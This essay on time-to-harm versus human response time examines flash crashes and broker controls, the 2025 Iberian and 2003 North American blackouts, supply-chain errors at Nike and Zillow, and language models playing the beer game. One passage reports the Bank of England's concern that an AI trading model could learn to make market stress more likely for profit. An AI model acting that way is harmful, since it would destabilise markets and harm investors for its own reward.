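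The study examined 5,140 crashes and spikes from four turbulent months, using the same definition. Sweep orders had started 68% of them, and an exchange's automatic routing had started another 5%. The rest could not be classified. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were part of a sweep.

Johnson and colleagues had argued against regulation as the cause because crashes and spikes were about equally common, and a faulty rule for crashes should produce mostly crashes. That argument counts against one-sided rules, such as restrictions on short selling, but not against the routing rules, which affect buyers and sellers in the same way.

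The timing of the events also suggests that speed isn't the only cause. October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, had 2,919 of them, almost 16% of the total for 62 months. Buyers and sellers became scarce that month, but trading computers didn't briefly become much faster. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events across several years and concluded that liquidity, the supply of people and programs willing to trade near the current price, plays a dominant role in producing them.

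High-frequency trading firms may still be responsible. Ordinary investors can't send sweep orders, and Golub and colleagues think high-frequency firms probably caused most of the crashes. The routing rules may explain how a crash can happen, and the firms' behaviour may explain why it happens when it does.

Most of the earlier studies that Golub and colleagues review found that automated trading improves markets on average, for example by narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices. They object that looking at averages misses rare events. A later study, by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues in 2018, looked directly at extreme price movements, though over ten-second intervals. Fast traders on the Nasdaq exchange tended to dampen these movements by trading against them. But when several stocks moved sharply at once, the fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied. If that holds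 generally, fast traders steady a market during small disturbances but stop doing so during large ones.

The average event in Golub's sample lasted 0.41 seconds. That is about twice as long as a person needs to press a button when a light comes on, but too short for a supervisor to have stopped the event. The margin isn't necessarily negative, though, because the damage may never reach the tolerable loss. An average event involved about 14,000 shares and a price change of 2.45%. At an assumed price of $50 a share, that is roughly $700,000 of trading, and someone who missed the fair price by half the change on average would lose about $9,000, which a bank can absorb.

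Other events do far more damage in the same time. In March 2012 the exchange operator BATS offered its own shares to the public for the first time. They started trading at $15.25 and fell to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and the company withdrew them later that day. Even the smaller events made trading more expensive for other people. In Golub's sample the gap between the best buying and selling prices rose from 0.24% to 0.58% and stayed wide for at least a minute.

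### Controls that act before the order leaves

If people can't intervene in time, they have to set limits in advance. The SEC requires this of brokers under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. It must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that seem to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

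The rule had applied to Knight for a year when the router failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it, mainly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight and fined the firm $12 million, on top of the $460 million it had already lost.

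Rule 15c3-5 leaves the thresholds to each broker. The European Union's equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, is more specific about time. Firms that trade by algorithm must monitor their trading in real time, and their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firms must also have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use.

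At Knight's average rate, five seconds of trading would have produced about $12 million of unwanted positions and a loss of about $850,000. The positions would have been six times the account's limit, but the loss would have been less than 0.2% of the eventual total. A five-second alert is therefore fast enough to be useful, and most of the delay would come from the human response. Knight's senior staff saw the position at the opening and still needed three-quarters of an hour to stop the trading.

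The kill function alone might not have helped much either. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo trades, and Knight's router turned its orders into trades almost immediately and then sent more. Another RTS 6 requirement fits this fault better. Firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy, and a system that reaches the limit must shut itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The employee makes that decision after the system has stopped, when a delay does little harm. This still depends on the firm choosing a sensible limit and applying it to every component that can send orders, including code it believes it has stopped using.

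Such limits apply to one firm at a time, but the flash crash came from many firms' programs reacting to each other. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern about AI in April 2025. It warned that widespread use of similar AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

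The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2025) that AI could either stabilise markets or make crises more intense, depending partly on how severe the shock is. They have also suggested that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet measured such a crisis. Simple programs were enough to bring about the 2010 crash within minutes, so the speed isn't new. But AI could affect more of the financial system at once, and its decisions may be harder to reconstruct than a rule to sell 9% of trading volume.

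How quickly a central bank responds would then matter as much as how quickly a broker does. Central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend to a market in trouble, which can take days of meetings. Danielsson and Uthemann have proposed lending facilities that start automatically under set conditions. Banks would have less time to pull out of the market before help arrived, but they might also take more risks if they knew exactly when it would come.

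## Electricity grids

Grid engineers already rely on responses that start automatically under set conditions. A large power station can disconnect at any moment, and the rest of the grid then has a few seconds to make up for the loss. That is too little time to telephone another power station, so machines handle the first seconds. People decide beforehand how the machines will respond and restore the grid afterwards.

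### How rotating machines buy time

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. If one station drops out, customers keep drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the heavy rotors of the generators still running. This slows the rotors, and the grid's frequency, which follows their speed, falls below its normal 50 Hz (cycles per second), or 60 Hz in North America.

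A rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1% releases about 2% of the energy. If the rotors together store kinetic energy E at the normal frequency f0, and generation falls short by ΔP, the frequency at first falls at a rate of:

df/dt = f0·ΔP/(2E)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 150,000 megawatt-seconds and loses a station producing 1,500 MW. The frequency falls by 50 × 1,500/300,000 = 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 48.8 Hz after 4.8 seconds.

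By then the rotors would have given up less than 5% of their energy. But generators can run safely only within a narrow range of frequencies, and they disconnect to prevent damage if the frequency leaves that range. A falling frequency therefore causes the grid to collapse once it crosses a threshold, with most customers fully supplied until just before the collapse.

Halving the stored energy would halve the time to 2.4 seconds. Solar panels have no rotors, so replacing conventional stations with them shortens the time, unless other equipment makes up the difference. The same shortfall lowers the frequency less on a larger grid. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a shortfall of about 3,200 MW lowered the frequency of the grid covering eastern North America by only 0.1 Hz.

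The formula also shows how quickly other power stations have to respond. Suppose they replace the missing 1,500 MW at a steady pace over T seconds. The average shortfall during that time is half the initial shortfall, so the frequency falls by 0.125 × T Hz. To keep it above 48.8 Hz, they have to replace the whole loss within 9.6 seconds.

### Layers of control

Grids have several layers of control, which act at different speeds. The table's times for secondary control and manual reserves are for Spain and come from *2025-April-28*, a university blog's notes on the 2025 blackout.

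| Layer | When it acts | What it does | What people decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | At once | Rotors slow down and release energy | Which power stations are running |
| Automatic frequency response | Within seconds | Stations raise their output as the frequency falls | How much spare capacity to keep ready |
| Automatic load shedding | When the frequency falls below a set point | Relays disconnect blocks of customers | The set points, and which customers lose power first |
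| Secondary control | Within 30 seconds, for 15 minutes | A control system adjusts stations to bring the frequency back to normal | The size of the reserve |
| Operators | Over minutes, with the last manual reserves available within 30 minutes | They start other stations, change schedules and restore supply | Contracts, procedures and training |

*Automatic load shedding* blacks out some customers to keep the power on for the rest. It works in stages, disconnecting another block of customers each time the frequency stays below the next set point for long enough. Engineers decide how much loss is tolerable when they design the stages, because nobody has time to choose which districts to disconnect while the frequency is falling.

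Load shedding has become a less dependable safeguard. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, describes an international trend over the last five years in which load shedding disconnects less demand than planned. Rooftop solar panels are one likely reason. If a hypothetical district uses 100 MW and its panels produce 70 MW, cutting it off relieves the grid of only 30 MW. If the panels produce more than the district uses, cutting it off makes the shortage worse.

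After the automatic layers have dealt with a failure, operators have to get the grid ready to survive another. In 2003 the North American rules gave them 30 minutes to do this. One failure can make the next much more likely, because the power from a lost line moves onto neighbouring lines and strains them. If failures were independent and came every ten days on average (an invented figure), the chance of another within those 30 minutes would be only about 0.2%.

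### A voltage failure in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first to begin with voltage that was too high. Most of the automatic layers respond to frequency rather than voltage.

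Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, and it shows whether total generation matches demand. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of lines and equipment without doing any work for customers. If an area has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs, the voltage there rises. Reactive power doesn't travel far on a heavily loaded grid, so a surplus or shortage has to be corrected nearby.

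A power line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. A lightly loaded line carries little current, so it absorbs little reactive power and tends to raise the voltage, which makes it produce even more.

The two kinds of failure can therefore need opposite remedies. Disconnecting customers helps when the frequency is too low, but it can make high voltage worse by reducing the load on the lines.

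Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, denied that a lack of inertia caused the blackout. Some early commentators had blamed low inertia because Spain was getting much of its power from solar panels. Red Eléctrica had an interest in the answer, but the panel's simulations support its conclusion. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, says that even with more inertia the Spanish and Portuguese generators would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by a British energy research centre, also rejects the inertia explanation.

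### The morning before the collapse

The voltage had been getting more variable since about 9 a.m., with the first significant swings at 10:30. Power and voltage then oscillated for several minutes from 12:03 and again from 12:19. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines. Both measures raised the voltage.

Spain controlled much of its voltage by hand. Grid operators connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage is high and disconnect them when it is low. The voltage dipped during the oscillations, so the operators disconnected some reactors that they needed again a few minutes later.

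EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. The programs that check whether a grid could survive another failure typically run every five, ten or fifteen minutes. Even with a five-minute cycle, operators working at that pace would make about 12 changes between checks without knowing whether the grid was still safe. It isn't public which of these programs the Spanish control room had.

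EPRI's sponsors own power stations on the Spanish grid, so they have an interest in a review that draws attention to the operators. But the list of switching actions comes from the ENTSO-E panel's earlier factual report. Red Eléctrica blamed generators for absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. The panel found that several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and that the operators had no automatic control of the reactors.

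Spanish rules had most wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, whatever the voltage was. At the highest ratio EPRI mentions (a power factor of 0.98), a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of power it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 Mvar less reactive power, even if the voltage is already rising. Plants that responded to the voltage would have absorbed more as it rose.

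### The last 90 seconds

At 12:32 the main grid's voltage was below 420 kilovolts (kV), within the normal range, and the oscillations had died down. Power Magazine gives these times for what happened next.

| Time | Event | Seconds until Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts to rise, and large renewable plants begin cutting their output by about 500 MW in total | 79 |
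| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW | 22 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, cutting off 727 MW | 3 |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, cutting off 928 MW | 1–2 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 0 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
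| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | – |

Operators had only 22 seconds between the first large disconnection and the moment the grid began to fall out of step. The usual figure for the cascade, about 90 seconds, counts from when the voltage started to rise. At that point an operator would have seen a normal voltage going up, as it had several times that morning.

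About 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use when the voltage started its final rise. ENTSO-E says operators could not connect the rest in time because switching by hand takes too long. At one action every 25 seconds, the fastest pace that morning, they could have taken about three more actions before the grid began to fall out of step. Several people could have worked in parallel, but they would have had to start as soon as the voltage began to rise.

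Spain's voltage limits also left very little margin. The grid could run at up to 435 kV, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. EPRI found that the voltage in some places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. At half a kilovolt per second, a 5 kV gap closes in ten seconds. Most of Europe uses an upper limit of 420 kV, which would have left a gap of 15 to 20 kV, or 30 to 40 seconds at the same rate, and helped automatic equipment much more than people.

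The rules for classifying grid incidents are also suited to slower failures. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post reproducing part of the final report, says that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The rules count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so Spain had no voltage violation under those rules, even though high voltage caused a total blackout there.

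The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. EPRI says France already has it on about half of such equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a grid fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 reactors and similar devices switched automatically in quick succession. EPRI says this helped prevent a collapse. An operator working at the Spanish control room's pace would have needed almost 15 minutes for 35 actions.

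Operators had much more time earlier in the day. EPRI argues that after the high voltages at about 10:30, they could have moved the grid into a more cautious state by starting hydroelectric stations that control voltage automatically. In recordings that Endesa supplied, the grid's operators said they were short of such stations in the south. They mentioned the market's order, which puts the cheapest stations first, as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't show whether the operators thought they could override that order.

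Two hours is long enough to start a hydroelectric station, so the margin may have been positive that morning. To use that time, the operators would have had to recognise the danger. They could see the voltage, but pv magazine reports that they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power needed to control it and what generators were supplying.

### How protection spread the failure

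A generator disconnects when the voltage is too high because staying connected could damage it. In Spain, the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and more generators disconnected.

Suppose each plant that disconnects causes an average of g others to do so. If g is 0.8, one disconnection leads to an average of five in total, including the first, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If g is 1 or more, the average total has no limit, and the cascade may continue until no plants are left. The same threshold applies to computer worms. For a grid, g depends on how close the voltage is to the set points at which plants disconnect, so it can change from safe to dangerous within minutes.

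The settings also made g larger than necessary. The panel found that some plants disconnected at voltages below those the rules required them to withstand, and some did so without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, although the panel could not establish why most of the early ones happened. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the first plants near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16.460 and the next at 12:33:16.820, an interval of 0.36 seconds, which is too short for anyone to intervene.

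Thousands of rooftop solar systems may also have disconnected. Data from two manufacturers showed that these systems disconnected as the voltage on the main grid rose. Grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

The falling frequency then triggered automatic load shedding. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* gives a frequency of 48 Hz for this stage. The panel confirmed that the load shedding worked as designed, but it could not stop a failure caused by high voltage. EPRI thinks that disconnecting customers may have raised the voltage further. This is plausible because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage, but the generators were already disconnecting, so load shedding can't have started the cascade.

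Protection also kept the blackout from spreading. The lines to France disconnected automatically when the two sides fell out of step, and France lost power only briefly, in a small area of the south. So engineers can't prevent cascades simply by making protection slower. A generator that stays connected too long may also be damaged and unable to help restore the grid. Engineers have to choose settings that keep equipment connected through a brief disturbance but disconnect it before it is damaged, and they have to check how thousands of these settings work together.

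### The slower failure of 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. In this case, people had time to act. The blackout began on FirstEnergy's grid in northern Ohio. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm system in the company's control room failed, and it did not work again until after the blackout. A monitoring program at the regional coordinator, MISO, had been ineffective since 12:15 p.m. because of inaccurate data.

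The alarm failure did not itself harm the grid. Investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures from the conditions at 3:05 p.m., and the grid could have coped with any one of them. At that moment, the first of several high-voltage lines disconnected because it had touched an overgrown tree. This left the grid unsafe, because either of two further failures would have immediately overloaded other lines.

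Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, who had more alarms than they could read, operators in Ohio had none and had to piece the situation together from telephone calls. Staff at the Perry nuclear power station rang FirstEnergy at 3:36 p.m. to ask about voltage spikes, and again at 3:42 to say the spikes were continuing and the station's generator was close to disconnecting. By about 3:46, FirstEnergy, MISO and neighbouring companies had begun to realise that the grid was in danger.

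By then, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Nobody tried, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought it might already have been too late. People therefore had about 41 minutes to act after the first line failed, and they used nearly all of that time to find out that something was wrong.

The full cascade started at 4:05:57 p.m., when another important line, from Sammis to Star, disconnected. By about 4:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands, and large parts of it had no power. The first line had failed an hour before the cascade, but for the last 20 minutes of that hour it may have been too late to prevent it.

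With working alarms, the operators would have known about the first line failure almost at once, but it is less certain that they would have acted in time. Cutting 1,500 MW would have meant deliberately disconnecting more than a fifth of the Cleveland-Akron area's peak demand to prevent a disaster that might not have happened. FirstEnergy had no plan for the most serious single failure it could face, the loss of the Perry station, and its operators lacked emergency training. In hindsight, a 1,500 MW cut looks small, because the blackout eventually disconnected 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much.

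Frequency gave no useful warning in 2003 either. It was normal until 4:09 p.m., because total generation still matched demand while individual lines were overloading. In Spain, it started to fall only in the last seconds. An operator who watches only the frequency can therefore miss a failure developing in one part of the grid.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body that set the reliability rules, attributes the blackout to what people did or failed to do before the Sammis-Star line disconnected, including the failure to keep trees away from power lines. Trees grow slowly, so FirstEnergy had months to cut them back and could have prevented the first line failure without a quick response.

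### Getting the power back

Restoring a grid takes far longer than losing it. Some power stations can do a *black start*, meaning they can start without outside electricity. Operators use these stations to supply small, separate areas, then add customers and other stations, and eventually connect the areas. After the 2025 blackout, Spain's grid operator also drew power from France and Morocco.

Operators have to go slowly because an island stores little energy. One that stores 1,500 MW·s has a hundredth as much as the large grid in the earlier example. By the frequency formula, connecting 15 MW of customers makes its frequency fall at first by 50 × 15/3,000 = 0.25 Hz per second, as fast as losing a 1,500 MW station did on the large grid. If operators connect too much at once, the island collapses and they have to start again.

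Several attempts to build islands in Spain failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. Some black-start stations were hard to start, and wind and solar plants that operators couldn't control made the islands unstable. Telephones also failed at power stations and local distribution companies, so the people who had to coordinate each step could not always reach each other.

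Portugal's grid was fully restored after about 12 hours, at 12:22 a.m., and Spain's after almost 16 hours, at around 4 a.m. By 7 a.m. Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand. In 2003, parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

People could do little in the final seconds, but they could still shorten the hours without power that followed, which caused most of the harm. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup, independent of public networks, for telephones and control signals. These measures could shorten the next blackout, though they would not have stopped the cascade.

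## Logistics planning and other slow processes

Orders, shipments and stock move over days or weeks, so purchasing and production seem easier to oversee than a power grid. A planner who spots a mistake early can often cancel an order at little or no cost. But planning errors also take a long time to show, and by then the company may have to pay for the goods anyway.

### Where a planning error becomes irreversible

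Suppose a planning program overestimates demand, so a shoe company orders 10,000 too many pairs at $20 each. These figures are invented.

| Week | Step | Cost of undoing the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program puts the wrong forecast into the plan | Nothing |
| 1 | The company releases the order | $10,000 cancellation fee |
| 4 | The factory starts cutting material | $80,000 for material and labour |
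| 10 | The ship sails | $200,000, less whatever another buyer will pay |
| 15 | The shoes reach the shops | The discount needed to sell them |
| 20 | Sales are clearly too low | The same, or more at the end of the season |

If the tolerable loss is $50,000, T_h is four weeks, because cancelling costs more than that once the factory has started. The mistake appears in the sales figures 16 weeks later, so this is a case of hidden accumulation. Someone has to question the order to catch the mistake in time.

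A company that orders too few shoes has a different deadline for correcting the mistake. If delivery takes 15 weeks and the season starts in week 30, the company can order the missing shoes as late as week 15. After that, it needs a faster and more expensive way to get them.

### Why small errors are hard to see

Sales vary from week to week even when the forecast is right. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of σ pairs, and the program orders b pairs too many every week. After n weeks, chance alone moves the average error by about σ/√n. A planner who waits until the average error is twice that size will typically need:

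n = (2σ/b)² weeks

The surplus grows by b pairs a week, so it reaches a limit of L* pairs after L*/b weeks. Halving the error doubles the time-to-harm but quadruples the time needed to notice it. With a σ of 20 and a limit of 200 surplus pairs:

| Error per week | Weeks to notice | Surplus by then | Weeks to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs | 4 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 pairs | 16 | 160 | 20 |
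| 5 pairs | 64 | 320 | 40 |

In this example, the planner notices the two larger errors in time but not the smallest. The calculation assumes that the program doesn't subtract the growing surplus from its next orders. Most planning programs do subtract it, but they can't if their stock records are wrong.

### The beer game

People also find it hard to correct a slow process once they notice a problem. Sterman studied this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987 working paper; journal article 1989), using the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship what their customer has ordered, if they have it, and decide how much to order themselves. For most players, beer arrives at least four weeks after they order it. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order for a case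 costs $1. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

The public bought four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on. Nothing else changed, but orders swung widely. They peaked at an average of 15 cases a week for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. The factories' peak came in week 20, when demand had been steady for 15 weeks.

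Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records. The teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information the players had, would have cost $204. The best possible play might have cost less, so the teams spent roughly ten times the optimum or more. Costs tended to be slightly higher in the discarded games, so the average slightly understates the cost across all 48.

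The main cause was that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman estimated how much of this beer each player took into account, from 0 (forgetting an order until it arrived) to 1 (counting all of it), and the average was 0.34. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet. One factory player ignored outstanding orders completely, ordered 50 cases a week at the peak, and ended up with 69 in stock.

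The players checked their stock every week, so they noticed shortages quickly. But they misjudged t_effect, the delay before an action works, and kept correcting a problem they had already corrected. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch how much customers had bought, most drew a large rise and fall, and blamed customers for swings that the players had caused.

Better information doesn't fully solve this. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the swings persisted even when all players knew how likely each level of demand was. Sharing stock data in the same experiments reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025). Practice may help more, since Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they repeated the game. But a game takes about 90 minutes,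 while the swings in Sterman's experiments lasted 21 simulated weeks on average. At that pace, a real planner would get only two or three such lessons a year.

### How a small change grows

The *bullwhip effect* is the growth of swings in orders as they pass from shop to factory. It can occur even if nobody forgets an order. As a simple example, suppose that orders and goods arrive immediately and that each company keeps stock equal to its latest week's sales. When its sales rise, it orders enough to replace what it sold and raise its stock to the new level.

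| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 | 110 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 260 | 0 | 120 |

The increase doubles at every step, so a 10% rise in sales makes the factory produce 160% more one week and produce nothing the next, even though each company follows a sensible rule. A manager at the factory would easily notice orders jumping from 100 to 180, but could not tell that customers want only ten more, and so would be misled about the cause.

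### Nike's planning software, 2000–2001

In the summer of 2000, Nike started using planning software from i2 Technologies. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* reports that staff duplicated some orders by entering them in both the old system and the new one. Nike ended up with too many of some shoes and too few of others.

Nike says it had fixed the faults by November 2000, according to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, so someone there must have noticed them by the autumn. For the repair, programmers and business staff had to move data between two parts of the software by hand, sometimes every week, and consultants built databases to bypass other parts.

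Investors heard about the problem on 26 February 2001, two days before the end of Nike's third financial quarter. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Nike expected to lose $80 million to $100 million in shoe sales that quarter and that its shares fell 19%. The company forecast earnings of 34 to 38 cents a share, while analysts had expected 53 cents.

According to Nike's dates, people fixed the software within about five months of the onset, but much of the harm came later. Nike lost the sales between December and February, and it expected to need another six to nine months to sell the surplus shoes. But eWeek reported that Nike needed those six to nine months to fix the system. If that is right, the response took at least a year.

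The two companies disagreed about the cause. Nike called the software slow, faulty and badly integrated, but admitted that its planners had too little training. The chief executive of i2, Sanjiv Sidhu, said Nike hadn't followed advice on how to introduce the software, but accepted part of the blame because i2's engineers had led the work. Market conditions seem a weak explanation, since Nike's chairman, Phil Knight, described the rest of the market as mostly healthy. According to CIO, Nike's larger mistake was believing that software could predict demand from past sales.

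The duplicate orders, at least, were unrelated to prediction, and comparing the orders in the two systems could have exposed them within a day, probably before any factory had started work on them.

### Zillow's home buying, 2021

The American property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It used computer models to estimate how long each home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. The dates below come mainly from two orders by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholders' lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022) and *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024). The orders summarise the shareholders' allegations and are not findings of fact. Michigan Public (2021) reported the numbers of homes.

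| 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Zillow announces that in some markets its automatic valuation will serve as a first offer, without a pricing expert |
| Late May or June to August | Managers raise offers by 4% to 8% on average (alleged) |
| July to September | Zillow buys 9,680 homes and sells 3,032 |
| 17–18 October | Bloomberg reports a pause in new purchases, and Zillow confirms it |
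| 2 November | Zillow announces that it will close the business |

The first sign that Zillow was mispricing homes was an unexpectedly high profit. It aimed to make or lose no more than 2% on a home, but in the second quarter it made almost 6%, partly because house prices had risen so fast. The shareholders claim that managers added a percentage to the offers because Zillow believed it was underestimating price rises and was also missing its buying targets. Like the players in the beer game, the managers were reacting to outdated information. Zillow still had to renovate the homes it bought at the higher prices, so it wouldn't know what they would sell for until months later, and a shortage of contractors made that wait longer. During the third quarter, Zillow bought about three homes for each one it sold, so it didn't yet know the sale prices of most of its purchases.

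Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, or $3.3 million a day if spread evenly over 92 days. At that rate, losses would reach a tolerable limit of $100 million (an invented figure) in about 30 days, which is T_h. The pause came 109 days after 1 July, so the margin was about minus 79 days. The true onset was before 1 July, because sellers accept offers some time before the sale closes.

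The pause didn't end the losses either. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it hadn't yet bought when the quarter began. It had presumably already signed contracts for many of them. The fourth quarter made up nearly half of the expected total loss of up to $569 million, which was more than Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company also said the business needed too much capital. In October, the company had blamed shortages of labour and supplies. The shareholders blame management for raising offers and for paying contractors so little that they refused work.

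The accounts don't settle the dispute. According to the 2024 order, Zillow said it had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes. Spread over those homes, the loss was about $32,000 each, or roughly 8% of $400,000, which was about the average price of the 7,000 homes it tried to sell in November. The alleged increases of 4% to 8% could explain much of the loss, but so could a forecast that was 8% too high.

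The difference affects how soon Zillow could have responded. A forecasting error would have shown up only as homes sold, but Zillow could have measured the increases on the day managers approved them. The shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) also claims that employees repeatedly warned that the company was overpaying. If so, people detected the problem early, and the delay was in deciding what to do about it.

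### AI agents in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put language models in all four positions of the beer game. They ran each model 30 times for 25 simulated weeks and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had costs 33% lower on average than the student teams, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower.

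Results differed widely between runs, even though demand and instructions were identical each time, and the averages do not show this. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Setup | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
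| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The reported savings imply that student teams' costs averaged between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run therefore cost more than a typical student team's run, although the model's average cost was much lower.

Small differences between runs grew over time and from the retailer to the factory. In week 15, Qwen's retailer orders barely differed between runs but its factory orders differed widely, so someone watching only the retailer would have seen little wrong. The differences appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, because its mistakes were systematic. Like Sterman's players, it overreacted to shortages and didn't account for beer already on order.

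The cap limited each agent's total spending to twice what customer demand required. Long and colleagues give its saving for Qwen as 22% in one part of the paper and 3% in another, so its effect on the average cost is uncertain. The 45% cut in the cost of the worst run is a more useful result. Training on simulated games worked better still, but only when the model learned from all four positions together. Training a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs, gave worse results than no training.

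*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that language models produce the bullwhip effect and make short-sighted decisions, but reported that their decisions were more stable than people's. Both findings can be true if people vary even more than the models do. These are simulations with simple rules, and the models Long and colleagues tested are smaller or older than the strongest available in late 2026. The costs are therefore a poor guide to how a current system would run a real supply chain.

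### How often people have to check

A long time-to-harm helps only if someone looks before it runs out. Suppose people check a process every I weeks. Once a check reveals a problem, the rest of the response takes another R weeks. In the worst case, the error begins just after a check, and nobody sees it until the next one. To be sure of arriving in time, they need:

I + R < T_h

If T_h is eight weeks and R is five, a weekly check leads to a response within six weeks, which is fast enough. With a check every four weeks, the response can take up to nine weeks. People would respond too late whenever an error began in the first week after a check, which is a quarter of the time. The average alone would make this schedule look safe, because errors start on average halfway between checks and the average response therefore takes seven weeks.

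The rule assumes that the first check after onset can reveal the error. If the error becomes visible only after t_v weeks, the condition is:

t_v + I + R < T_h

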